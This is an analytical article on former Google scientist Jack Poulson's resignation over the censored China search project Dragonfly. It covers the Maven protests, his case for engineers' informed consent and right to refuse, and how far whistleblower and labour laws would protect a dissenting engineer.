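# Jack Poulson's advocacy for tech worker dissent and whistleblower protections

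## Poulson's resignation from Google and the protests before it

Jack Poulson is an applied mathematician who resigned from Google in August 2018 over Project Dragonfly, a prototype search engine for China that met the government's demands for censorship and surveillance. He has since argued publicly that engineers should know what their work is for and be free to refuse it, and that people who raise concerns need protection from their employers. In *Declaration of Jack Poulson*, a statement to a California court, Poulson (2024) says he was earlier an assistant professor of computational science and engineering at Georgia Tech and of mathematics at Stanford. In 2019 he founded Tech Inquiry, a nonprofit that investigates how surveillance and weapons companies deal with governments.

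Poulson joined Google in May 2016 and became a senior research scientist. The Intercept, which broke the news of his resignation, described his field as "international query analysis", which involved making Google's search more accurate across many languages. He worked at the Mountain View headquarters until he moved to Toronto in July 2017. By the time he resigned, Google's staff had already had one long dispute with management over what the company was building.

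### Project Maven and the AI Principles

That dispute concerned Project Maven, a Pentagon programme using AI to analyse drone footage. Google became a subcontractor on it in 2017. *Inside Google's Civil War* (Kowitt, 2019) reported that most of the staff learned of the work only the following year, when an employee wrote an unauthorised post about it on the company's internal social network. Executives told worried employees that Maven was defensive, but some still feared that Google's technology would eventually make drone strikes more lethal and that one military contract would lead to others. The argument that the work supported "our" military did not always persuade a workforce spread around the world.

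Several senior engineers had raised concerns with management before most of their colleagues knew about Project Maven. Employees then wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to cancel it. At a company-wide meeting in March 2018, a woman who had left the Department of Defense to avoid contributing to military technology asked how she could now tell management that this was not okay. Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, answered that being able to ask the question there was itself a powerful voice. Organizers kept a question about Maven on the agenda every week and counted the people who quit. Management held three town halls on the ethics of AI. In April the letter to Pichai reached The New York Times.

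*Google Employees Push Back on Government Surveillance Contracts* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the protest included more than 4,000 signatures and about a dozen resignations. Kowitt reports that the signatures eventually approached 5,000. In June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew the contract, but it did not cancel it early.

Pichai later played down the staff's influence ("We don't run the company by referendum") and told a conference that he had listened to the people actually building AI. Poulson credits the protesters for Google's decision to give up Maven. In his New York Times op-ed *I Used to Work for Google. I Am a Conscientious Objector* (2019), he traced their campaign to the "Group of Nine", engineers who had earlier refused to build a security feature that Google needed for an Air Force contract. The timing fits Poulson's account better than Pichai's, since management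 had spent the spring defending Maven to staff and gave it up about two months after the letter became public.

In the same month, Google published its AI Principles, in which it promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. It also ruled out building or releasing any technology "whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights." Poulson built much of his case against Dragonfly on that last clause. The word "purpose" weakens the clause, because a company can always answer that a search engine's purpose is to find things for people, whatever it leaves out. Google's executives later defended Dragonfly in roughly those terms. Google removed the promise on weapons and surveillance from its public website in February 2025, according to Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back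 off on military contracts*.

### What Google built for China

Google had run a censored search engine in China from 2006 to 2010. It withdrew, citing censorship, the blocking of websites and the hacking of Gmail accounts. Brin said at the time that he saw "earmarks of totalitarianism" there. Poulson told The Intercept that he agreed with Brin's argument and that this was the company he had joined.

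On 1 August 2018 The Intercept revealed that Google was secretly developing an Android search app for China. The app would remove material on subjects such as democracy, human rights, dissidents and peaceful protest. Only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 employees had known about it. Poulson was not among them, although code he had written to improve search could have gone into the app.

He gave the most specific account of the design under his own name in a letter to the Senate Commerce Committee dated 24 September 2018, which appears in full in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Examining Safeguards for Consumer Data Privacy* (2025), the printed record of a hearing held that week. He said that he could directly verify the following:

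- A prototype interface would let a Chinese joint-venture company look up a person's searches by phone number.
- A blacklist that followed Chinese government demands covered "human rights" in English, "Nobel prize" and "student protest" in Mandarin, and a great many phrases naming Xi Jinping or other Communist Party figures.
- Code ensured that users in China who searched for air quality would see only data that the government had approved.
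- The internal privacy review had failed catastrophically, and one of the reviewers had described it as "actively subverted".

Poulson had never worked on Dragonfly, but he explained in an essay for The Intercept how he could verify these disclosures. Most of Google's source code was open to all its engineers, and in August he and his colleagues searched it and shared what they found. Google had restricted access to much of the project, but some parts were still visible, including a blacklist, the air-quality code and the link between searches and phone numbers.

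Poulson's point about the privacy review is weaker evidence because he was passing on another person's description. The Intercept's *Former Google Scientist Tells Senate to Act* gave the background, citing unnamed sources. The engineers on Dragonfly had told the privacy reviewers that the code did not involve user data, and the reviewers approved parts of it on that basis. After the press exposed the project, the reviewers looked again and found a system that tied searches to a phone number and tracked users' movements, IP addresses and the links they clicked. They concluded that their colleagues had deliberately misled them.

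### August and September 2018

On the day the news about Dragonfly broke, an employee who had worked on the project wrote on an internal forum that it was "just as bad as the leak mentions". Poulson began asking his team and his managers whether the company had an official response. Staff expected one at the next company-wide meeting, but the company gave no substantive answer there to what Poulson described as hundreds of appeals from employees, and he gave two weeks' notice.

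His resignation notice was a six-page document setting out his objections, addressed to his manager and the rest of the company. He circulated it on 20 August on an internal network that most employees could read. His last day was 31 August, eleven days later. That is slightly less than two weeks, so he may have told his managers shortly before he posted the letter.

In his resignation letter, Poulson called Google's plan a "forfeiture of our values" in exchange for access to the Chinese market, and warned that other governments would point to the concession when they made their own demands. He wrote that he had to resign to avoid contributing to, or profiting from, "the erosion of protection for dissidents". He also told The Intercept that he worried about storing customer data on the Chinese mainland, where security agencies could access it. Some colleagues urged him to wait, since Google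 might still drop the launch. He answered that if he waited for the decision, he would have no chance of changing it, "whereas if I resign beforehand, then there's some chance of impact."

Poulson spent his remaining time handing over projects and discussing the letter with increasingly senior managers. On his second-to-last evening, which would be 30 August, he met Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research. By Poulson's account, Dean argued that the system would censor only a small number of queries and likened China's surveillance to the secret warrants that American authorities obtain under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Poulson found the meeting disappointing. The next day he worked late to finish his last handover and left his badge and laptop in an empty office.

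Some press accounts say that Poulson quit the day after he met Dean. *Tech Workers Now Want to Know*, a New York Times story of 7 October 2018, places the meeting "last month", which would be September, after Poulson had left. The accounts are consistent if "quit" means that he left the office for the last time. But they could mislead readers into thinking that he resigned because of Dean's answers. Poulson had given notice well over a week before the meeting, so Dean could at most have persuaded him to withdraw it.

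Poulson later wrote that, at his exit interview, Google told him it could forgive his politics so long as he did not do "something unforgivable, like speaking to the press." He says he had no intention of doing so, but he changed his mind after reading an interview in which John Hennessy, the chair of Google's parent company Alphabet, remarked that forms of censorship exist virtually everywhere. The Intercept reported his resignation on 13 September and published his letter six days later. Google would not discuss him, citing a policy of not commenting on individual employees. Poulson was particularly angry that a joint letter from 14 human rights organisations had had no influence inside the company. "I'd rather stand with the human rights organizations in this dispute," he said, in remarks carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google employees are quitting over the company's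 secretive China search project*.

Poulson sent his letter to the Senate on 24 September, two days before Google's chief privacy officer, Keith Enright, was due to testify. Besides giving the technical details, he pointed out that Dragonfly was well under way when Google published its AI Principles. He asked the senators to put the 14 organisations' concerns to Enright, and closed by asking them to protect future whistleblowers. At the hearing, Senator Ted Cruz pressed Enright repeatedly on Dragonfly. Enright replied that he was "not clear on the contours" of what the project included.

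### How large a part he played

Poulson took no part in the Maven protest. The evidence for his reasons is an undated interview transcript. The interviewer, summarising an earlier podcast, said that Poulson had recently come from academia and had kept his head down to protect his career. The interviewer added that Poulson had worried about looking like a hypocrite, because as an academic he had been a contractor for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Poulson did not dispute the summary, but the evidence for the second reason is weaker because he did not discuss DARPA in that conversation.

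Poulson said he had "just stood up fairly strongly in academia" in a dispute over public funds that, as he saw it, were going into private intellectual property. After that, he said, he was trying to make sure he still had a career. Resigning in protest once is one thing, he said, "but doing it twice is a bit harder."

*Jack Poulson*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which helps AI workers find legal advice, gives a somewhat different impression. According to AIWI, ethical risks concerned Poulson throughout his two years at Google, and Maven, which he regarded as a militarization of corporate AI, was one of the projects that troubled him. The two accounts are compatible, since he could have objected to Maven without saying so. But "throughout" is probably too strong for Maven, because most employees first heard of the contract in early 2018. AIWI also doesn't describe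 anything he did about Maven at the time.

Poulson did act against Dragonfly, though mostly alone. He was working remotely from Toronto and said he "was disconnected from any internal organizing efforts". More than 1,400 employees signed a petition asking for an ombudsman and for more openness about what they were building. In his resignation letter, Poulson urged executives to address the petition's demands, but nothing suggests that he helped organize it. He told The Intercept that he was one of about five people to resign over the project, and later told Kowitt that he was the sixth or seventh to cite it as a reason for leaving.

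He was nonetheless hard on those who stayed. "It's incredible how little solidarity there is on this," he told The Intercept, adding that he understood the proper response to a serious ethical disagreement was to resign. This was a demanding standard from someone who had not joined the Maven protest a few months before, and his later remarks about his career suggest that he came to see why people fail to meet it.

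### How Dragonfly ended

Kowitt reported that by the end of 2018 Google had told everyone on Dragonfly that it was moving them to other work. According to some press coverage, the project continued into early 2019. In July 2019 Google's vice president for government affairs and public policy told the Senate Judiciary Committee, "we have terminated Project Dragonfly". The executive did not rule out a return to the Chinese search market and said only that Google would consult "key stakeholders" first.

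By then Google had been under pressure over Dragonfly for almost a year. Vice President Mike Pence called for an end to the project in the weeks after the September hearing. In December the House Judiciary Committee questioned Pichai about it. More than 60 human rights and digital rights groups kept demanding that Google end it. Employees published their own open letter. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *We are Google employees. Google must drop Dragonfly* reproduces passages in which they warned that Dragonfly would make it harder for Google to deny other countries similar concessions.

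Much of this would have happened without Poulson. The Intercept's first report, the petition and the letter from the 14 organisations all came before he went public. AIWI cautions that the outcomes were not solely his doing, but it lists two congressional hearings as results of the case, which seems too generous for the first. That hearing, in September, dealt with consumer privacy in general, and the committee had called witnesses from AT&T, Amazon, Apple, Twitter and Charter as well as Google before Poulson wrote to it. His narrower contribution was to put checkable details of Dragonfly's design into the congressional record under his own name while Google was leaving journalists' questions about the project unanswered. Reporters covering the hearing used those details.

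The privacy team probably did more damage to the project than anyone outside the company. Several outlets reported at the end of 2018 that a clash with privacy and security staff, whom the project's leaders had kept uninformed, had effectively ended it. Google disputed part of these reports, and its director of security and privacy said she had seen no sidelining. The reviewers had turned against Dragonfly when they re-examined the code after the August leak, and no account, including Poulson's own, connects their opposition to his resignation. Writing in The New York Times in April 2019, three months before Google confirmed the termination, Poulson reviewed the bad press, Pence's demand and the two hearings, and concluded that "the only major setback" to Dragonfly had come from the privacy team standing up to management.

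## His argument for informed consent and a right to refuse

Poulson made his case piecemeal, in a resignation letter, several interviews and an op-ed, mostly between August 2018 and the summer of 2019. Put together, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Engineers at large technology companies often cannot tell what their work is for.
2. They can consent to the work only if the company tells them, which matters most when lives or human rights are at stake.
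3. They need to be able to object early, while a project still counts as research.
4. A refusal has force when colleagues share it.

The claim about what engineers know has strong evidence. The other claims have less, and some of the cases that support them also show those claims' limits.

### What engineers can know

At Google, Poulson worked on bringing a variety of languages into search. He did not at first think his research could be part of Dragonfly, but then noticed that Chinese had appeared on his project's list of languages. "Most people don't know the holistic scope of what they're building," he told The New York Times, in a story the Bend Bulletin also ran as *In tech, workers fight for transparency* (2018). He said that only fairly senior people know where the work is going.

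The list of languages is weak evidence by itself, because many people outside mainland China search in Chinese and Google had ordinary reasons to serve them well. But the episode shows how little he could find out. He was a senior research scientist with access to most of the company's source code, and he still had to ask the head of AI whether his own work would contribute to censorship.

Part of the difficulty is that large companies build many products on shared systems. Search, Maps and Gmail, for example, all use Google's storage system Colossus. Laura Nolan, a software engineer who left Google over Project Maven, told the Times that most engineers there would find it very hard to be sure they were not contributing to such projects.

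Some of the ignorance is deliberate. The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project* (2018) reported that some Dragonfly staff risked losing their jobs if they discussed the project with colleagues outside it. Yonatan Zunger, a senior engineer who worked on its privacy review, said that even the teams within the project had little contact with one another. Clarifai, a New York AI start-up that also worked on Maven, put a small team in a room with paper over the windows, which employees called "The Chamber of Secrets". Three people who knew about the work told the Times that even the eight people in the room did not fully understand its purpose. The chief executive had described it as a government project that involved "analytics" or "surveillance" and would "save lives". Clarifai disputes this, saying that it briefed everyone at the start, that the whole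 team agreed to the work, and that it gave other work to the two people who declined.

If Clarifai's version is right, the company did more or less what Poulson asks for. A manager can easily tell eight people what they are building, but Google would find it much harder to tell the engineers behind Colossus everything their work supports.

### Consent to what

Poulson told The Guardian in 2019 that Tech Inquiry's goal was to give tech workers "informed consent" where their work could cost lives or lead to the "suppression of human rights or freedoms". Tech Brew's *New report reveals details on controversial Pentagon surveillance project, and more* (2021) quotes the remark. The phrase is familiar from medicine, where a patient hears the risks of a treatment before agreeing to it. The analogy is imperfect because a patient accepts a risk to their own body, whereas the people at risk from Dragonfly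 were users in China, and no engineer at Google could consent for them. Poulson's version mainly protects the engineer's conscience and protects the public only indirectly, if enough engineers refuse or one of them speaks out.

Others wanted this too. Meyer (2018) reported in *Google Employees Outraged Over Its Chinese Search Engine* that the signatories of the Dragonfly petition, known as Code Yellow, complained that they lacked "the information required to make ethically-informed decisions". They also asked for "a seat at the table", which goes further than consent because it would give employees some influence over the decision.

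Poulson's 2019 wording is fairly narrow. RNZ's *Tech companies are evolving into military contractors* (2023) summarised his view more broadly, as a right to know about projects that employees "may find ethically unacceptable", though this phrasing may be the broadcaster's rather than his. The narrower version is easier to defend because a company could in principle list its projects that touch on weapons, censorship or surveillance, but it could not predict what each employee will find unacceptable.

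His idea of complicity is harder to reconcile with a right to refuse particular tasks. He told The Intercept (2018) that he could not "be complicit as a shareholder and citizen of the company", and in his resignation letter he objected to profiting from Dragonfly as well as contributing to it. Laura Nolan similarly said that if Google was doing something she found unacceptable, she was contributing to it. On this view, an engineer who declines a task but keeps the job and the shares is still complicit. A right to refuse would therefore not have been enough for Poulson in August 2018, though it would help people who mainly want to avoid working on a project they object to.

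### Objecting before launch

Poulson argues that research gets a "free pass" until launch, citing the use of children's queries on YouTube as data. Meanwhile, the team becomes invested in launching, and engineers grow used to things they first opposed. He also said on *The Tech Worker Resistance*, an episode of the Firefox podcast IRL, that people on the scientific side of the company treat anyone who raises ethical issues as unprofessional and a distraction from "the real work".

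Google's description of its own procedure partly supports his argument. In November 2018, Google (2018) said that the final launch of any product depended on "a full, final privacy review", and that Dragonfly had never reached that stage. By then, engineers had been working on it for well over a year and had already used real people's data. According to The Intercept's *Google's Secret China Project "Effectively Ended" After Internal Confrontation* (2018), they took large sets of search queries from 265.com, a Chinese web directory that Google owned. They looked up what Google would return for those queries, checked which of the websites China's firewall blocked, and compiled a list of thousands of banned sites for the prototype.

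However, Google's normal procedure for research put tight limits on analysing people's queries and called for the privacy staff to review such work. The Dragonfly engineers broke these rules, and the privacy staff knew nothing about the 265.com data until the press reported it.

Zunger's experience fits Poulson's claim less well. At some of the first meetings about Dragonfly, in early 2017, he warned that Chinese users could face interrogation or detention for their searches. He and his colleagues then wrote a privacy report of more than a dozen pages. Scott Beaumont, Google's head of operations in China, opposed the review from the start, and when senior leaders met to discuss the matter in June 2017, nobody told Zunger. He could hardly have objected much earlier, yet his objection had no visible effect. The privacy staff got the 265.com data cut off only after the project became public.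 Publicity seems to have mattered more than timing, although an objection after launch would presumably have had even less chance of succeeding.

Poulson told IRL that a number of engineers had persuaded their managers to take them off Dragonfly for ethical reasons. Until the story broke, they could not explain why to the rest of the company, so their refusals could do little to encourage others to refuse.

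### The air-gap refusal

In his op-ed for The New York Times, Poulson conceded that complaints from a single rank-and-file engineer will not make a company act against its financial interests. As an example of a refusal that worked, he cites the Group of Nine, the Google engineers whom he credits with inspiring the Maven protest.

Early in 2018 these engineers, who worked in Google's cloud division, declined to build a security feature called an air gap, which physically separates computers from others on a network. It lets an agency keep its data on its own hardware rather than on machines shared with other customers. Bloomberg News' *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018) reported that Amazon and Microsoft already had the certificates that let them hold sensitive or classified government data, but Google did not. Without an air gap, Google might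 struggle to win parts of JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. One source said Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, heard the engineers out and told them the company would postpone the feature. Another said the group got the feature's scope reduced.

Poulson treats the engineers' boycott as the start of a trend, and Bloomberg's sources also called it a catalyst for the larger protests. But he credits it with more than Bloomberg could establish. He writes that the engineers prevented Google from accepting an Air Force contract, and that Google's inability to complete the federal certifications helped push it out of JEDI. In June 2018 it was unclear whether Google had abandoned the air gap or still planned to build it. Poulson was writing ten months later and may have known more.

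In 2013, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about government surveillance, several Google engineers confronted Hölzle over allegations that the company had helped, and threatened to resign. The Group of Nine instead stayed and refused one particular task. That is closer to what Poulson means by a conscientious objector, a worker who refuses a task on grounds of conscience whether or not it is illegal. His argument for a right to refuse is a shift from September 2018, when he said that the proper response to a serious ethical disagreement was to resign.

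Unlike most engineers, the Nine knew what the feature was for, and their colleagues looked up to them. Their leverage probably did not come from their skills, since the air gap was not very difficult to build and Google could easily have found other people to do it. If the group had been less influential, Google might have done so.

### Human rights, ethics and politics

In *Google and Censorship*, Taghabon (2018) asked Poulson what he would advise others in the industry who shared his frustrations. Poulson argued that human rights are better defined than ethics, and that ethics is better defined than politics. He therefore advised workers who can point to a human rights violation to keep the conversation on human rights. Those who cannot, he said, should argue from ethics, and from politics only if they have no ethical argument.

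Poulson said that companies repeatedly describe any pushback as coming from a vocal political minority, and that people who tried to stand up for ethics were told it was "just your politics". His own exit interview fits the pattern, since Google offered to forgive his "politics" although he had objected on human rights grounds.

The companies have a point that the dissenters are outnumbered. The 1,400 people who had signed the Code Yellow petition by mid-August 2018 were less than 2 percent of Google's staff, and the 4,000 who signed against Maven were about 5 percent of its full-time staff. Poulson told IRL that "a huge fraction" of the company still defended the censorship. Being outnumbered matters if the dispute is about politics, but much less if it is about human rights, because there are standards outside the company and organisations that specialise in applying them. This helps to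 explain his anger that Google gave no weight to a consensus among 14 such organisations.

The ranking suits Dragonfly, whose blacklist included the words "human rights", better than it suits Maven. The Maven petitioners wrote that Google "should not be in the business of war", a line that the Heritage Foundation's *Google Searching for Moral High Ground in the Wrong Places* quotes to attack it. The petitioners' position is ethical or political, since human rights law does not forbid a country to have an army. By Poulson's ranking, people who objected to all military work had a weaker case than he did, even though his idea of informed consent covers loss of life as well as human rights.

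Poulson also had to defend his right to object. By his account, many of Google's employees from mainland China believed that only Chinese citizens should have a say. He replied with what he called the central thesis of his resignation letter, that a concession in one country weakens protection everywhere. If Google gave up on basic human rights activism in China, he argued, nobody could expect an American company to protect more controversial activists at home, such as labour organisers and those involved in Occupy, Standing Rock and Black Lives Matter.

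About 60 organisations made a similar prediction in an open letter, Citizen Lab's *Response to Google on Project Dragonfly, China, and Human Rights* (2018). They expected other governments to follow China's lead and set off a race to the bottom. This is plausible, but Google ended Dragonfly before anyone could test it. The argument may also concede too much, because it suggests that outsiders may object only if they have something to lose. Poulson told IRL that international human rights standards are not optional, and if so, he did not need a personal stake to object.

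### Google's case for secrecy

Sundar Pichai told staff in August 2018 that Google had always had confidential projects, and that people had been more likely to hear about them when the company was smaller. He said full transparency "can cause issues" while teams are still exploring and debating. Jeff Dean showed Poulson a draft company email stating that Google "won't and shouldn't provide 100 percent transparency to every Googler". It cited customer confidentiality and product teams' freedom to innovate.

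This objection has considerable merit. Customers can reasonably expect privacy about what they buy, many exploratory projects never ship, and anything Google tells 88,000 people is likely to reach the press. Diane Greene, then head of Google's cloud business, cited the risk of leaks as her reason for not promptly correcting a figure she had given staff for the value of the Maven contract. But her delay also supports Poulson's argument, because it left employees debating the contract with wrong information.

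Walker (2018), Google's senior vice president for global affairs, applied the argument to Dragonfly in *Response from Google to letter from human rights groups*, writing that the company had built an internal product to understand what search in China might look like and was "not close to launching" it. Poulson has a good answer to this. In its AI Principles, Google had promised not to "design or deploy" technology whose purpose contravened human rights, so even a prototype could break the promise. The project also seems to have gone well beyond exploration. According to The Intercept, staff were told to prepare for a launch between January and April 2019, and in July 2018 the head of search, Ben Gomes, wanted something that could be "brought off the shelf and quickly deployed".

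His answer on secrecy in general is less complete. Disclosure only where lives or rights are at stake is far short of 100 percent transparency, but somebody inside the company has to decide which confidential projects qualify. That could easily be an executive like Beaumont, who wanted the project kept quiet. In the Times story, Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, described a more modest approach that would give employees an explanation but no right to refuse. He said employees want clarity about a company's principles, and that understanding the thinking behind a decision helps them even if they disagree with it.

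### The comparison with American surveillance

Dean's comparison with American surveillance orders is publicly known only from Poulson's accounts. Poulson told the Times that Dean said Google complied with the US government's surveillance requests and asked whether it should leave the American market in protest. He told IRL that Dean had argued the American orders might be just as invasive and that Poulson could not prove otherwise.

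This has some force. The orders are secret, so an ordinary employee cannot check. Someone who has worked for two years at a company that obeys one government's secret demands also needs a reason for objecting to another's.

Poulson treated the comparison as a false equivalence, but in his essay for The Intercept he replied mostly with examples of censorship, such as the blacklist and the air-quality data. These examples are effective against a related defence from Pichai, who had said that Google would not need to censor "well over 99 percent" of queries. That percentage does not measure how much the remaining queries matter. However, the examples do not settle the point about surveillance.

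He came closer to an answer in his op-ed, where he recalled that Yahoo had given Chinese police the account details of Shi Tao, a journalist who then went to prison, and defended this as compliance with ordinary law enforcement. But the best answer is in Zunger's privacy report. In China, unlike in Europe or North America, Google would find it difficult or impossible to fight government requests in court, refuse to build surveillance systems, or notify people of how their data might be used. This difference holds however invasive American orders are.

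### General-purpose tools

Fortune (2019) reported that when Microsoft employees asked the company to cancel its contract with ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, chief executive Satya Nadella replied that Microsoft was supporting email, calendar and document systems and was not contributing to family separations. A right to refuse any work that could end up helping such an agency would cover nearly everything a company like Microsoft makes.

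Poulson wrote in his op-ed that companies can no longer build tools "without regard to who uses the technology and for what purpose". His clearest example is Cisco, which members of the religious movement Falun Gong sued, alleging that it built a system for the Chinese government to track them. An employer could tell an engineer the purpose of such a product in a sentence. In a later interview, Poulson extended the point to cloud computing. He said selling it to an army is not like selling a pile of steel, because he had seen Amazon market facial and emotion recognition to intelligence agencies as part of the package.

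This covers features that a company builds or markets for a particular use, but not large AI models, which have no single use. In 2026 Google agreed to let the US military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". A researcher at Google DeepMind told Beatrice Nolan of Fortune that improvements they had pushed for might now do harm without enough oversight, and that many colleagues did not know about the deal. Employees had warned in a letter quoted by HR Grapevine (2026) that such uses could happen "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who signed the letter, said the main response had been to encourage staff to trust leadership to sign good contracts, according to The Next Web.

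Under Poulson's principle, Google would at least have to tell its staff that the contract exists. But engineers who improved Gemini before the deal could not have consented to it, and they cannot take their work back. Even those who stay and ask will not learn what the military does with the model. Poulson's argument gives them little more than a reason to stop contributing.

### Who decides national policy

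The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, called Google's employees "profoundly ignorant" in a way that threatened national security. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, made a more careful argument in February 2026, during a dispute with the AI company Anthropic over its limits on military use. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026), he said that no company should "dictate a new set of policies" beyond those that Congress had passed. He thinks Congress, the president and the agencies should make those rules. His argument applies at least as well to a company's engineers, who are also unelected. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, took a milder line, according to TechSpot. He told staff he was comfortable with Google helping elected governments on matters like biosecurity and cybersecurity.

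Poulson's reply also appeals to democracy. In his resignation letter he called dissent "fundamental to functioning democracies", and in his op-ed he valued it partly because it alerts the public to what companies are doing. This is a fair answer when the work is secret, since voters cannot judge a programme they have never heard of. A single conscientious objector also does not overrule anyone. The Pentagon can find another engineer, just as countries that excuse people from military service on grounds of conscience can still fight wars.

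A shared refusal is harder to defend in this way, because the people who join it usually want to stop the work. The Group of Nine impressed Poulson because a handful of engineers delayed something Google needed to sell to the government. He later had the chance to discuss such questions with defence and intelligence officials at confidential meetings, though he says in IOL's *Meet the former Google employee, who is connecting the dots* that he is not sure he influenced their opinions. He does not seem to have explained why a small group of employees should be able to block work that Congress has openly approved, except where it violates human rights. Michael's objection still applies to the large amount of military work that is lawful and does not clearly violate those rights.

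## The protections he has called for and what the law provides

Google's warning to Poulson not to speak to the press was one of several attempts to contain the news about Dragonfly. On 5 September 2018, days after he left, an engineer whom Google had asked to work on the project posted a memo about it to an internal mailing list for ethical concerns. According to The Intercept (2018), the memo soon disappeared. Human resources staff then emailed people they believed had opened or saved it and ordered them to delete their copies. The emails contained trackers that recorded when each recipient read them.

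Pichai had told staff three weeks earlier that the China plan was "exploratory". The memo's author counted at least 215 people who appeared to work on Dragonfly full time, and wrote that the leadership's description "seems wrong". The order deprived employees of evidence they could have used to check Pichai's statement, though Google may also have had ordinary reasons to object to a document that identified colleagues and described unreleased software. The Intercept's account relies on unnamed sources, and Google did not comment.

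Google had an investigations team known as "stopleaks". A former employee told The Intercept that during the Maven dispute the team monitored jokes and memes on an internal board for signs of how staff felt. Poulson later said, in remarks reported by Business Insider, that senior managers treated preventing leaks as their "number one priority". He recalled a senior engineer taking the microphone at a company-wide meeting to swear at the leakers. He thought the campaign against leaks let Google avoid dealing with the reasons people leaked.

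Some Google staff in Britain had a written version of the warning Poulson received. Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, reported that their contracts barred them for life from disparaging the company. Sofia Liguori, the DeepMind engineer who had signed the letter against Google's Pentagon deal, resigned in October 2026 and criticised Google anyway. She said she had always been prepared for dismissal, but that the risk of Google suing her was "different". In early November an executive told UK staff that Google would not enforce the clause against people who criticise it after leaving. New hires' contracts will omit the clause, but existing contracts will not change, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Current staff therefore have to rely on a promise,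 which protects them less than a change to their contracts would.

### What he asked for

Inside Google, Poulson backed the Code Yellow petition. "Code Yellow" is Google's term for an urgent engineering problem. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Letter 1,400 Google Workers Sent Leadership in Protest* published the text, in which the signatories asked for:

1. An ethics review structure that included rank-and-file employees.
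2. Ombudspeople, with employees having a meaningful say in choosing them.
3. Enough transparency for each person to make "an individual ethical choice about what they work on".
4. Published ethical assessments of Dragonfly, Maven and the air gap, and regular communication about new areas of concern.

Employees would have learned much more under these demands, but the demands include no explicit right to refuse a task and no ban on retaliation. An engineer who objected after learning what a project was for could still have lost their job.

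Poulson raised retaliation more directly with Congress, telling the Senate Commerce Committee that Google's leadership would be "clamping down" on the kind of internal investigation that had brought Dragonfly to light. He asked the senators to protect "the environment needed for future whistleblowers" by guaranteeing ethical transparency and oversight across Silicon Valley, The Intercept reported. He did not propose a particular law. The 14 human rights organisations had included a section on protecting whistleblowers in their own letter, published by Human Rights Watch (2018). They noted that Google had declined to answer questions about Dragonfly on the grounds that the reports came from "leaks".

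His requests were more specific by April 2019. In his op-ed for The New York Times, he asked legislators in North America to guarantee explicit protections for whistleblowers and, ideally, to support an instrument that binds businesses to uphold human rights under international law. He wanted human rights organisations to keep pressing for legal protection of whistleblowers, conscientious objectors and the organising that collective action requires. He also suggested that civil society create a legal defence fund, which might lead more people to come forward.

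AIWI found that his case led to no change in policy or legislation. The laws that have followed had other sponsors, and Poulson does not appear to have endorsed any of them. The Signals Network's *The Tech Worker Handbook* does list him among the people consulted for its legal guide. In the United States, a great deal depends on whether the conduct at issue breaks a law, a regulation, a company policy or a duty to inform shareholders, and the guide includes this among the first things a worker should ask.

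### An engineer who objects to lawful work

Suppose a software engineer at a large AI company in California is assigned to build a system that lets police search camera footage for a particular person. The project is lawful and unclassified. She refuses to work on it, then tells her colleagues what the system is for, and then tells a reporter. The table shows whether each law would protect her.

| Law | Refusing | Telling colleagues | Telling a reporter | What could change the answer |
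|---|---|---|---|---|
| At-will employment rules | No | No | No | An illegal task, or a religious objection |
| Right to concerted activity | No | Perhaps | Perhaps | Acting with others over working conditions |
| Federal whistleblower statutes | No | No | No | Fraud or another listed wrong, reported to a manager, an agency or Congress |
| Silenced No More Act | No | No | No | An unlawful act at work, such as harassment |
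| SB 53 | No | No | No | A job in managing AI risk, and a catastrophic danger reported to a manager or the government |
| EU Whistleblower Directive (if she worked in the EU) | No | No | No | A breach of EU law, normally reported to the authorities before the press |

At-will employment is the default in nearly every American state. It lets an employer dismiss someone for any reason the law does not specifically forbid. California forbids dismissing people for refusing to break the law, but this engineer's project is legal.

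Religious objectors have a better chance. Federal civil rights law requires employers to accommodate religious beliefs unless doing so would impose a substantial burden on the business. Federal rules extend this to moral beliefs held as strongly as religious ones, but not to political opinions. In 1981 the Supreme Court held that Indiana could not deny unemployment benefits to Eddie Thomas, a Jehovah's Witness who quit when his employer transferred him to making tank turrets. The ruling did not protect his job, but it shows that American law can recognise an objection to making weapons. Poulson's advice to avoid arguing from politics would be sensible here too.

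The right to concerted activity comes from the National Labor Relations Act, which covers most private-sector employees but not supervisors. It protects employees who act together, or try to get others to join them, to advance their interests as workers. The engineer would have a better claim if she asked her colleagues to press for a right to decline surveillance work than if she only told them that the customer was objectionable. How far the Act covers disputes about a company's customers is uncertain.

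The Act also offers little protection for the kind of refusal Poulson admired. It generally protects workers who walk out together, but not those who refuse one part of their job while drawing pay for the rest, even if they act as a group. The Group of Nine, who refused only to work on the air gap, might therefore have had more protection if they had stopped work altogether.

The Act can cover talking to the press, but the engineer would need to connect her criticism to working conditions. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking their station's programmes without mentioning their dispute over working terms. The engineer could lose protection for the same reason if she spoke only about what her software does to the public.

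Each federal whistleblower statute protects only certain kinds of reports to certain recipients. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, for example, protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud or breaches of securities rules to a manager, a federal agency or Congress. A federal appeals court ruled in 2011 that the Act does not cover disclosures to the press, in the case of two auditors whom Boeing dismissed after they spoke to a Seattle newspaper. A separate law for employees of federal contractors is somewhat broader, since it includes gross waste, abuse of authority and dangers to public safety connected with a contract, but it does not cover disclosures to the press either. Poulson sent his letter to the Senate, which is an approved recipient, but its subject was probably not covered because he was reporting censorship rather than fraud. He had already resigned, so his main legal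 risk was a lawsuit over confidentiality.

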